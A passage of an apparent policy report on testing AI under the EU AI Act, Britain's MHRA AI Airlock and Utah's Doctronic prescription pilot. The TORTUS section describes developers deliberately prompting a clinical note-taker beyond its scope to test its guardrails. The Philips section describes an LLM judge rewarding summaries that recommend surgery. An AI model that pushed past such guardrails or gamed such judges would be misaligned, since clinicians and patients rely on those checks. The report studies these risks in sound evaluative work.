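Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* covers the remaining conditions, most of which concern the people in the test. The recital that Mishcon de Reya prints beside the consent rule, Article 61, explains that lawmakers wanted guarantees because of what such tests might do to individuals. Before the pilot starts, the company must tell Els in clear language:

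- what the test is for, how long her part in it will last and what inconvenience it may cause her
- that she can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason and without suffering for it
- how to ask for a ranking to be reversed or disregarded
- whom to contact, and the number of the test.

The company must record and date each participant's consent and give them a copy. Police forces can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards.

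Consent must be freely given, which is difficult to ensure when the party asking for it also decides who gets the job. Els may well suspect that refusing will count against her, even if the form says it won't. The chain could reduce this worry by having recruiters judge the applications of people who refuse, without telling the recruiters whether an applicant refused or was never asked.

Refusals also make the test less informative. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants have long gaps in their careers, and half of those 40 refuse because they expect software to treat them badly. The pilot then includes only 20 people like Els. Even if the software treated all 20 fairly, it could still misjudge one in eight such applicants in wider use. The start-up can make up some of the loss with a virtual test on invented applications, but it can't reasonably pressure people to take part.

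The Act gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. An applicant with dyslexia, for example, might need the consent form read aloud and a check that spelling mistakes don't lower their ranking. The Act leaves such details to the plan. It also doesn't list poverty or unemployment as reasons for this protection, although they make it hard for a jobseeker to refuse to take part.

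If Els joins the test, she can later withdraw and ask the start-up to delete her personal data immediately and permanently. Withdrawal does not undo what the start-up has already done with the data. For example, if it had already used her application to correct the software, it would not have to reverse the correction.

The most demanding condition is that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's outputs effectively. If the chain has filled all 60 jobs by the time Els complains, moving her from 310th to 40th in the ranking does not help her. The chain would have to keep some jobs open until applicants have had time to object, or ask a recruiter to judge every application before seeing the ranking. A lender has the same problem when it refuses a mortgage and the seller finds another buyer. For decisions like these, companies should probably do most of their testing in shadow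 form, and use a live pilot only to learn how recruiters or loan officers respond to the software.

Qualified people from both the start-up and the chain must oversee the pilot. Inspectors from the market surveillance authority can arrive unannounced. The start-up has to report any serious incident, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so it would have to report proven discrimination. It must then fix the problem at once, or suspend or end the test. It is liable for any damage, as it would be in a sandbox, but unlike the sandbox rules, Article 60 gives it no relief from fines.

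Els loses the right to refuse when the test ends and the chain buys the finished product. Under the high-risk rules, the chain will have to tell applicants that it uses such software, but it will not need their consent. This makes sense after a good test, because the software should be safer than when Els tried it, but after a poor test, later applicants face the same faults with less protection.

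### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The original Act gave member states until 2 August 2026 to open at least one national sandbox each, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* still shows. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect less than a week before that date, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Countries can share a sandbox or join an existing one. Spain created a pilot programme by royal decree in November 2023 and chose twelve projects for it in 2025. The AI Office must publish a list of existing and planned sandboxes.

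The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and credit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. Until then, the Ghent start-up can sell its software without meeting those duties. If it lawfully sells a first copy before they begin, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but for now the start-up could launch its software with less paperwork under the AI Act than it would need for a proper live test.

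The gap between the two new dates is also too short for a six-month test. If a national sandbox opens on the last permitted day, a company that joins that day will finish such a test two months after the duties have begun.

Other changes make testing easier. Article 60 used to cover only the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit. It now also covers AI in certain products with their own European safety laws, including medical devices. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems* lets member states create their own frameworks for real-world tests of AI in another group of products, such as machinery and aircraft.

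The final law allows the AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole Union but does not require it to, and sets no date. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in January, when the law was still a proposal, that the sandbox would operate from 2028. The sandbox would be for systems that the AI Office supervises, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and smaller firms would have priority. If the Ghent start-up uses an unrelated developer's model, as most start-ups do, it will probably deal with a national authority.

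The Commission must also adopt an implementing act, a regulation that details how sandboxes work. It consulted on a draft until 30 December 2025. Under that draft, small firms would take part for free, while authorities could recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The Omnibus later added subjects that the act must cover, including how data protection authorities take part in supervision.

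On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on a separate recommendation about sandboxes in general. Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, explains that it is not binding and that the Commission proposed it for areas that European sandbox law does not yet cover. So it does not change Els's rights under the AI Act. According to the Council's statement, reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), member states should set clear rules on who can take part, who is liable and how a product leaves the sandbox for the market. They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. Unlike the AI Act's sandboxes, the sandboxes it covers may temporarily exempt companies from particular legal requirements.

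Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that the proposal was more ambitious than it looked and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If so, a badly measured test could become the reason for dropping a useful rule, which would also affect people who never took part in a test. The recommendation encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, but according to a Dutch government briefing, 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), the Commission prepared no impact assessment for its own proposal.

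### Is relief from fines worth having?

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin when a company puts its product on the market. Few of them apply to a company running a virtual test before that point, so a promise not to fine it offers little protection. Even a live pilot doesn't count as putting the product on the market if it meets the Act's conditions. The main duties for hiring software don't apply until December 2027.

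The relief is worth more under other laws. Data protection law applies from the moment the start-up opens the first old application, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small firm that isn't sure whether it may lawfully use those applications therefore has a good reason to want the data protection authority involved in the test. A company loses the relief if it ignores the plan. Article 57 does not make clear whether a company that followed official guidance during the test is still protected if the same fault is discovered after launch.

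For most companies, the guidance is probably more useful than the immunity. Under the Act's recitals, sandboxes should focus on questions where the law is uncertain. A start-up that already knows what the law requires may do better to test under Article 60, or on its own computers, and avoid months of meetings.

### Weak authorities and lenient countries

A company that wants little scrutiny could choose to test in a country with an overworked authority and a law that treats 30 days of silence as approval. Article 58, included in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, makes this more tempting for sandboxes, because taking part in one country's sandbox is meant to have the same legal effect across the Union.

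Lawmakers' answer is the implementing act, which should give every sandbox the same basic rules. A lenient test is also of limited benefit to a company, because the company must meet the same requirements before selling the product anywhere in the Union, and authorities in other countries can act if the product turns out to be unsafe. But common rules on applications and exit reports don't ensure that officials read plans closely. Participants also live in the lenient country, so they bear the risk even if stricter authorities find the fault later.

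Staffing is the harder problem. Someone checking a claim like the imaginary bank's 30,000 clean cases has to ask how many of the cases were rewordings of the same story and how many harms the grader missed. The Act requires member states to give their authorities sufficient resources, but EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Smaller countries can share a sandbox, ask the Commission for technical help or bring in outside laboratories. These measures would help authorities check statistics, but they do less for a live pilot, where someone has to be available when the ranking goes wrong.

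Even a well-staffed authority has competing aims. The five objectives that Article 57 lists for sandboxes include legal certainty, innovation and faster access to the market, but not consumer protection. Under the Act, officials must make sure that companies reduce significant risks, but they must also use their discretion to support innovation. An official who has spent a year helping a start-up may find it hard to recommend stopping the test.

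### When an exit report looks like a seal of safety

Article 57 requires the authorities and outside bodies that later check a product to take its exit report "positively into account", so that approval goes faster. This is reasonable when the report contains good evidence, because a sound test doesn't need repeating. But an exit report is not an approval, and hiring software usually gets no outside check before sale, because the maker carries out the required assessment itself. The sandbox may therefore be the only time an official looks closely at the software before the chain buys it.

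The start-up will want to advertise its written proof, and buyers could misread it, as the pharmacy chain's customers might. European consumer law forbids traders from falsely claiming that a public body has approved a product, but the start-up's customers are businesses, and its advertisement would be true.

Publishing the exit report would let buyers and applicants see how many people took part, which groups were too small to judge and which faults remained. Opponents of publication usually argue that companies would hide their failures from officials if competitors could read about them later. That is a fair reason to leave out trade secrets, but not the number of errors. Article 57 requires both sides to agree to publication, so an authority could ask the company to agree before the test starts, when the company doesn't yet know the results.

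## What did the British trials of medical AI find?

The MHRA has published long reports on both completed rounds of the AI Airlock, its sandbox for medical AI, whereas an EU authority may never publish what it learned from a sandbox test. The MHRA's reports are detailed enough for readers to check the main results, some of which mean less than they first seem to.

### Who took part, and what the regulator checked

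In autumn 2024 the MHRA gave developers two weeks to apply for a pilot round, and about 40 applied. Officials shortlisted nine and chose five. One became insolvent, and the other four completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025. The next round, phase 2, attracted 51 applications in summer 2025, and the MHRA accepted seven products. Three went through virtual tests, "real-world" tests and workshops, while the other four took part only in workshops.

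Pilot applicants had to show that their product might benefit patients, was new in some way, raised a difficult question for regulators and was ready for a trial. For anything beyond a workshop, they also needed their own data and somewhere to run the tests. These conditions made sense for a programme with only a few months for testing, but they favoured well-prepared companies that were happy to work with a regulator. The results may therefore make medical AI as a whole look better than it is.

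Taking part in the Airlock does not mean a product is approved. The MHRA used the pilot to learn where the rules for medical devices fit AI badly, and did not try to establish whether any product met them. It did not review the companies' technical files, some of which did not exist yet, or see the data they tested on. In phase 2, officials helped frame the questions and advised on methods. But the companies ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

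### Answers from a verified library

SmartGuideline, made by the company AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions about treatment. An ordinary language model composes an answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, so the answer can sound confident but give the wrong dose. SmartGuideline first searches a library of official British guidance on treatments and medicines, then passes the relevant extracts to a language model, which writes an answer based on them and cites the source. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. If the search finds nothing suitable, the software should decline to answer.

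In the pilot's main test, doctors asked either SmartGuideline or OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o questions drawn from official guidance, without knowing which one they were using. Human reviewers checked all 872 answers. ChatGPT-4o hallucinated in 23 of its 436 answers (5.3%), and SmartGuideline hallucinated in none of its 436.

SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be almost 0.7%, or about one answer in 145. Even that would be far better than ChatGPT-4o's result, so the difference between the two systems is hard to doubt. SmartGuideline's safety is less certain, because AutoMedica chose the size of the test to detect a gap of about five percentage points, which takes far fewer answers than finding a rare error.

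The questions also favoured the software, because they came from the same kind of guidance as its library. A doctor on a ward may ask about a patient with three illnesses that the guidelines treat separately. ChatGPT-4o was also easy to outperform, since it was a 2024 model working without the library. AutoMedica did not have time to compare SmartGuideline with doctors looking up the guidelines themselves, the practice it would replace.

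OncoFlow, another company in the pilot, also used retrieval, which matched cancer patients with treatment guidelines. It reported a hallucination rate of 3.4% and warned that its software might overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps. So retrieval alone does not eliminate hallucinations, and much depends on the library and on how readily the software declines to answer.

An early version of SmartGuideline declined too readily, reporting in 35 cases that it lacked information that was in its library. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives this as 35 of 333 tests, or 10.5%, while the pilot's main report gives 35 of 413, or 8.5%. The main report may have included ChatGPT-4o's 80 tests from that round in SmartGuideline's total, since 333 plus 80 is 413.

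AutoMedica improved the software, partly by adding data on medicines, and the later version left only 5 of 436 questions unanswered. Whether it answered could still depend on the wording. For example, it answered a question about signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needed a referral, but not one about the "referral criteria" for the same condition.

AutoMedica argued that these omissions carried no clinical risk, because they gave the doctor nothing to act on. But participants in the MHRA's workshop pointed out that missing information can sometimes do as much harm as false information. A doctor who reads that there isn't enough information may well conclude that no guidance exists and stop looking for it.

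### One model marking another's work

Philips used the pilot to study how to get enough test cases for safety testing. Its AutoImpression software, still at an early stage, drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. Collections of real reports contain few examples of some conditions, so Philips had a language model write 4,000 synthetic reports modelled on real ones from an American hospital. A language model then summarised the reports, and another scored the summaries for accuracy, clarity, completeness and whether they stuck to the report.

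Two radiologists reviewed the judge's scores for 70 summaries. They agreed with 84% of its scores for clarity, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness. The judge tended to give high marks, often nine out of ten. It also gave higher marks to summaries that recommended further action, whether or not the recommendation was appropriate. Some summaries recommended surgery, which a radiologist would not normally do.

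If a company trained its software on such a judge's scores, the software would learn to recommend more operations and its scores would rise. The MHRA calls this problem circularity. When one language model checks another, the check may reinforce errors they share. In Phase 2, NHS England tested a tool that summarises hospital records for discharge, and the MHRA similarly concluded that a language model's judgement was not enough on its own to assure safety.

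Human judgement wasn't a reliable standard either. When the two radiologists compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals, their scores showed no significant agreement. They tended to give opposite marks for how professional the language of the real reports was. The MHRA attributes this to there being too few reports, or to the radiologists having too little practice with the scale. Philips also ran out of time to test whether AutoImpression's summaries were clinically correct.

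### The TORTUS notes

The most informative case in phase 2 was TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The clinician must review the draft before saving it. The maker, TORTUS AI, has self-certified the product as a Class I medical device, the class with the lightest requirements, on the grounds that it documents care and does not advise on it. But a draft containing a diagnosis nobody made could influence the next doctor who reads it. TORTUS AI set out to measure how often its software produced such out-of-scope outputs and to test whether its two guardrails prevented them.

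One guardrail, the Shell, compares each piece of the draft with what people said in the consultation and removes or rewrites anything unsupported. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens what clinicians type into a box for extra information. It should block instructions such as a request to add the likely diagnosis and a treatment plan.

TORTUS AI began with simulated consultations. In each one, it used the text box to try wording that might push the software beyond its purpose. It then ran a shadow test on 580 real consultations, producing versions of each note with the guardrails on and off.

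To find out-of-scope outputs, the company's system split each note into short pieces and picked out those the transcript did not support. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, then assessed whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. A note counted as out-of-scope if at least one unsupported piece could affect such a decision.

| Guardrails switched on | Simulated notes with out-of-scope content | Real notes with out-of-scope content | Average share of each real note that was out of scope |
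|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 2.9% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% | 2.8% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 1.2% |

In its programme report, the MHRA concluded that a guardrail that worked in virtual tests had no significant effect in real use. It also concluded that out-of-scope content fell from about 39% of real notes to 20% with guardrails active. These findings are compatible because, according to the case study, the ineffective guardrail was the Context Guardrail and the improvement came from the Shell. With the Shell alone, the figure was 17%, slightly lower than with both.

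The Context Guardrail was seldom needed in real consultations, because clinicians rarely typed the kind of instruction it blocks. They typed something in the box in only 15% of consultations. When they did, the notes contained less unsupported material, probably because the software had another source to draw on.

With only the Context Guardrail on, the proportion of real notes with out-of-scope content fell from 39% to 30%, a large drop for a guardrail with no significant effect. But TORTUS AI applied its significance test to the average share of each note that was out of scope, which barely changed. The guardrail could also act only in the 87 of 580 consultations that had text in the box. A fall of nine percentage points is about 52 notes, and the guardrail seems unlikely to have cleaned up 52 of those 87. Some of the fall probably came from chance differences between runs of the language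 model.

The Context Guardrail could still be useful, because it protects against rare misuse, and 580 real consultations may well contain none. The simulated test, by contrast, put the provocation into every consultation, so it could not show how often the protection would matter.

### What counts as out of scope?

The examples of "out-of-scope output" that the MHRA published are errors in records, although the phrase suggests software that has taken on a new function, such as diagnosing patients. One note included advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. Another stated that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, but nobody had said so. A false statement about asbestos could still lead a doctor to overlook a lung disease.

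The grading was also very broad. Without guardrails, 3.0% of the pieces in an average real note had no support in the consultation, and GPT-5.2 flagged 2.9% as out of scope. The comparison is rough because these averages come from samples of different sizes, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly every unsupported statement. The 39% is therefore close to the share of notes with at least one hallucination.

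The MHRA's introduction to the case study treats hallucinations as safety risks that the maker must control, and discusses a higher regulatory class mainly for functions that the maker intends. TORTUS AI argues that the maker's intention may not be enough to determine the class, because software can influence medical decisions even when its maker didn't intend it to.

Both positions have an awkward consequence. If errors could change a product's class, a note-taker that made enough of them would become a diagnostic device. If only the maker's intention counts, a company that never looks for such errors can stay in Class I, where no outside body checks how it monitors its product. Requiring every maker to measure and report these errors would deal with much of the problem without settling the question of class.

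Such a requirement would have to cover omissions, which TORTUS AI dropped from its plan so that the analysis would be manageable. The Shell works partly by deleting text, which can remove true statements as well as false ones. A note that left out a patient's penicillin allergy would count as error-free in this test. AutoMedica had faced the same trade-off when its early safeguards against false answers also blocked true ones.

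Even with both guardrails on, the number of notes with errors becomes large in wide use. TORTUS AI analysed 53,681 real consultations over seven days to find out which medical specialties its customers worked in. If 20% of that many notes contained an unsupported statement of some importance, there would be about 10,700 such notes in a week. Clinicians are supposed to catch these statements when they review the drafts.

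### When clinicians stop checking

TORTUS AI also measured precision, the share of a note that the consultation supports. With both guardrails on, precision in real notes rose from 97.0% to 98.9%. Accuracy like this prompted the MHRA's warning that users may check a reliable system less closely.

A more accurate system could even leave more errors in patients' records. Suppose that 3% of the draft text is unsupported and clinicians catch 90% of it, so that 0.3% gets through. A better system reduces the unsupported text to 1.1%, but clinicians now trust it and catch only half, so 0.55% gets through. In this example, the better system is an improvement only if clinicians go on catching at least 73% of the errors. (The catch rates are invented, because TORTUS AI did not measure how carefully clinicians read the drafts.)

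The Airlock measured clinicians' behaviour over time only in its pilot. The company Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a dashboard for monitoring hospital AI, in Leeds and Glasgow. Staff read chest X-rays alongside an AI system's suggestions, and the dashboard tracked how often they agreed with it. Across 180 reports, agreement rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly steady in Leeds.

In its summary, the MHRA describes this as "a pattern of over-reliance". The detailed account more cautiously describes the rise as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without thinking it through. That caution is justified because the analysis was interim, the trial was planned for about 3,000 patients, and a single reader could have produced much of the trend. Agreement also rises when inexperienced readers correctly learn that the AI system detects things they miss.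 To tell learning from over-reliance, the researchers would need to check whether readers followed the system on the X-rays it got wrong.

The two groups of readers also differed in both experience and working hours. All four in Glasgow were trainees, and their sessions included nights and early mornings. In Leeds, three of the four had more than ten years' experience, and everyone worked normal hours. Fatigue and inexperience both make automation bias more likely, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

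Workshop participants in phase 2 suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend on a draft and how much of it they change. Both measures are easy to record but ambiguous, since a short review with no changes may mean the clinician was careless or the note was good. A hospital could learn more by giving staff practice notes with known errors and repeating the exercise every few months, although people tend to read more carefully in an exercise.

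Comparing the software with a perfect clinician would be unfair. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee this accuracy in their own notes. The advisers also proposed assessing how severe errors are as well as how frequent.

Some companies want to reduce human checking deliberately. DeepX Health, which makes software for assessing possible skin cancers, explored whether clinicians could confirm fewer of the software's results in stages, under a predetermined change control plan. A planned reduction at least has a date and someone responsible for it. If clinicians instead gradually start to skim without anyone having decided to reduce checking, the hospital may go on listing their review as a safeguard.

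### How a wellness coach becomes a medical device

Numan, which provides weight-loss treatment online, took part in phase 2 with Nu, a chatbot in its app that coaches customers on diet, exercise and motivation. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product, outside the rules for medical devices, but it was considering new features and wanted to know which of them would bring Nu under those rules.

Participants in a workshop in February 2026 considered four versions of Nu. The simplest gave general lifestyle advice. The second used information such as a customer's weight and sleep, and the third added blood test results that a clinician had reviewed. The most advanced also stored earlier conversations and combined all the information it had about the customer.

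Participants were comfortable with general advice and not much troubled by personal advice alone. They became doubtful when Nu explained a particular customer's blood results, and more so when it tracked those results over time. Telling customers that their iron is low sounds like information, but telling them that they have an iron deficiency, recommending supplements and checking again in three months sounds a lot like diagnosis, treatment and monitoring.

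Whether advice counts as medical can also depend on the customer's situation. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as ordinary lifestyle advice, but thought it could count as medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

Features that seem harmless one at a time can therefore make a product a medical device when combined. They can also create a danger that separate tests would miss. Suppose a 60-year-old man tells Nu in March that he is tired. In May his blood test shows low iron, and Nu uses both facts to suggest more red meat and spinach. Low iron at that age can be an early sign of bowel cancer, so the advice could delay a diagnosis. Testers who checked the memory and blood test features separately might never run this conversation. The MHRA therefore advises companies to review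 how features work together, as well as reviewing each new one.

Disclaimers were a weak defence. Participants treated a disclaimer as a meaningful sign that a product was not medical when they discussed product descriptions in general, but they paid much more attention to what Nu did when they considered specific versions of it. A label telling customers to see a doctor does little if the product answers their medical question in the rest of the conversation.

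A patient representative argued strongly that Nu would be more useful if it based its advice on a person's own history. Participants also noted that if makers restrict regulated products too tightly, patients may turn to general-purpose chatbots without those restrictions. But Nu might not know about an illness that changes what a normal blood result is for a particular customer, and its personal advice could then be wrong.

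The Numan case was based only on discussion. Technical problems prevented a live demonstration of the prototype, and nobody assessed whether its answers were correct or safe. Participants did not agree on exactly when Nu would become a medical device, and they may have been right not to, since the answer depends on the customer, the condition and the combination of features.

### How much weight can the results bear?

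Panakeia, another phase 2 company, ran a test that was easier to interpret because it could check its software against an independent answer. The software examines images of bowel cancer tissue for a defect in how tumour cells repair their DNA. The company compared its results with laboratory tests for 791 patients, and the person running the software did not know the laboratory results. The software detected 97.86% of the cases with the defect and correctly cleared 93.82% of the rest. For a clinical note, somebody has to decide what the note should have contained, and in the TORTUS test a language model did most of this.

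Panakeia, like the others, tested its own product. TORTUS AI has an interest in showing that its guardrails work, and it concluded that all makers of such software should consider a system for reducing hallucinations. But it also published the 20% figure and reported that the Context Guardrail didn't help in real use, which a company concerned only with publicity might have left out. The bigger problem with self-testing is that outsiders can't easily catch mistakes. For instance, TORTUS AI reports that with both guardrails on, 10% of simulated notes had out-of-scope content of any type, but 12% had one particular type of it. Unless these figures describe different sets of notes, at least one is wrong.

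The Airlock could not measure whether patients came to less harm, because the test outputs were not used in treatment. The trials therefore do not show whether fewer hallucinations in a note lead to fewer wrong prescriptions.

Independent evaluators studied both rounds, but they mostly examined how well the programme ran. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team held 29 interview sessions with 25 people and observed meetings. For phase 2, the research agency Woodnewton used surveys, interviews and observation, and found participants very satisfied with how the MHRA ran the programme. Their main complaint was that they wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or felt that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Technical experts thought testing should last six to twelve months, longer than phase 2 had allowed.

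Satisfaction is weak evidence of safety, especially because companies in the pilot said that taking part had raised their public profile and made them look more legitimate. One told the Nottingham team that the testing was "something we need to do anyway". The Airlock may therefore have brought some tests forward but added few that would not have happened otherwise. But earlier tests are useful if they find faults before a product spreads, and publishing the results lets other companies and hospitals learn from them.

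The British government has given the Airlock £1.2 million a year for 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA's priorities for this money include turning the findings into practical guidance, which participants had asked for. Some of the money would also be well spent on having someone other than the makers repeat a few of the tests.

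## What did Utah learn by testing AI prescription renewals on patients?

In January 2026, Utah announced that the company Doctronic was using an AI system to renew real patients' prescriptions. In the British trials, by contrast, nobody treated a patient on the basis of a test output. Utah has since published the contract, some early results and its exchange of letters with doctors who wanted it to suspend the pilot.

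The pilot's legal basis is SB 149, a 2024 law that created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Through its AI Learning Laboratory programme, the Office can sign what Utah calls "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which temporarily change, in writing, the rules that apply to a company during a test. Companies in any industry can apply. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Zach Boyd, the Office's director, says the programme is for products that Utah law forbids or may forbid, where the applicant can argue that legislators probably never meant to block them.

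### What the agreement allows

Suppose Carol lives two hours from her doctor in southern Utah, and her prescription for chlorthalidone, a high blood pressure drug on the pilot's list, has run out. She opens an account on Doctronic's website, proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name is hers. It then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records.

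A chatbot then asks Carol how well the drug is working, whether she has had side effects, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. If her answers fit the medical guidelines, the system sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. The renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If her answers raise a concern, the system passes her to a doctor. Carol can also ask for a doctor at any point, and so can her pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

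Normally only a licensed professional could authorise this renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to do so for 12 months. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. It also relaxes some rules for online medicine, so the AI system does not have to keep a medical record that Carol can see. A doctor whose name is on the renewal, but who never dealt with Carol, does not risk professional discipline for that alone.

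Other laws, including privacy laws, still apply. Utah also can't waive the federal law that reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. But the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The agreement covers 192 drugs, including common treatments for blood pressure, depression, asthma and diabetes, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI system cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Before the chatbot discusses the renewal, Doctronic must tell Carol that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the Office. Doctronic may not sell her data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. It also needs the Office's written permission to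 mention the agreement in its advertising, which reduces the risk that customers will mistake a test for official approval.

If the renewal harms Carol, she keeps her right to sue. Doctronic must report every month how many renewals the system approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it and what users complained about. It must also report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". But the agreement doesn't require anyone to contact every patient a few weeks later, so Doctronic may never find out if Carol collapses and an ambulance takes her to hospital.

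Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The ordinary rules then apply again.

### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor checks the renewals | New measures in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Before the pharmacy receives them | Share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, successful delivery to the pharmacy |
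| 2 | The next 1,000 | Afterwards, but still every one | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for 5–10% of them each month | Patients' satisfaction, speed |

Other accounts describe the phases differently. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check a 10% sample in the second phase, and Dinsmore says they check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The list has nine classes, so in Dinsmore's version doctors would check 2,250 renewals before the system acted alone. In the agreement's version, 250 patients are spread across 192 drugs, so some drugs may well reach the second phase before any patient has renewed them.

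Even if none of the first 250 patients were harmed, the rule of three would exclude only harm rates above about 1 in 80. After 1,250 patients without harm, the limit would be about 1 in 400. By the third phase, a wrong renewal would have at least a 90% chance of never being reviewed by a doctor.

The agreement also doesn't set any result that Doctronic must achieve before moving to the next phase, though it lists what the company must measure. The state told its Medical Licensing Board that the system would first have to show "consistent safety", which leaves officials to decide what that means after they have seen the results. They could use an agreement rate of 91% to justify either going ahead or waiting.

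None of the measures in the table is a health outcome, such as a fall, a bleed or a hospital stay. Doctronic promised a yearly review of clinical outcomes in the third phase. But the whole agreement was to last one year, so unless the state extended it, the first review would be due after the agreement expired.

### Was the earlier study a good reason to start?

When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was a comparison of its AI system with doctors in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The company's two founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, were among the study's authors. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results convinced them that the system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

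The diagnoses differed in 95 cases but the treatment plans in only four, so in at least 91 cases the study counted the plans as matching even though the system and the doctor disagreed about the most likely illness. This may be reasonable, because doctors treat many coughs the same way whatever the cause, but the researchers may also have defined a match loosely. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the system's performance better in 36.1% of them, but Doctronic did not report in its application how often they preferred the doctor's.

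A bigger problem is that urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so a system could do it perfectly and still be poor at renewals. People come to urgent care because something is wrong, and they describe it, whereas Carol feels well and wants her pills. The system has to notice any reason she should not have them, and she may not know of one. For example, chlorthalidone can lower blood potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm before the patient feels anything.

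A shadow test on old renewal requests would have been much closer to the task than the urgent-care study was. Doctronic could have included requests that doctors had refused, or had changed after a blood test, and counted how many of them the system would have approved. The urgent-care study was a fair reason to try the system with a doctor checking every renewal, which is how Utah began, but it provides little evidence about whether doctors can later stop checking every renewal.

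### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah released results from the first five months of testing. Press reports give percentages but no case numbers, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

Out of every 100 requests, the AI system recommended renewal in 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations, or about 65 of the 72. In the rest, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor reviewed those cases and accepted most of them, so at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. In about two of every 100 requests, the system recommended a renewal that neither doctor was ready to approve. Doctors thought the system was right to pass on about 19 of the 28 requests and too cautious with about nine.

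The 97% is the more favorable figure because the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated. If a second doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first accepted, and had objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the system's recommendations.

The 91% figure looks better given that doctors also disagree with each other. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Board, Utah officials report that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds in a larger sample, doctors would find the system's recommendations about as acceptable as another doctor's.

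But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. If Carol has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, the chatbot approves her renewal, the doctor sees nothing alarming in the conversation and approves it too, and the pilot records an agreement. This kind of review is much better at detecting bad reasoning than a missing fact, which is the more likely danger in a renewal.

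The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company will save money once it no longer needs them to check everything. Even honest doctors may check less closely as they get used to the system. Doctronic could test for this by planting wrong recommendations in the queue, as the imaginary bank did with its AI grader.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged 31% of its escalations too cautious. Patients would benefit if the engineers removed only the needless escalations. But doctors thought the other 69% were right, and a system that escalates less often may miss some of those too. It would also be a different system from the one the doctors checked. The state seems to understand this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the Office as saying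 it would like less overcaution in the long term but was not "rushing to see that happen".

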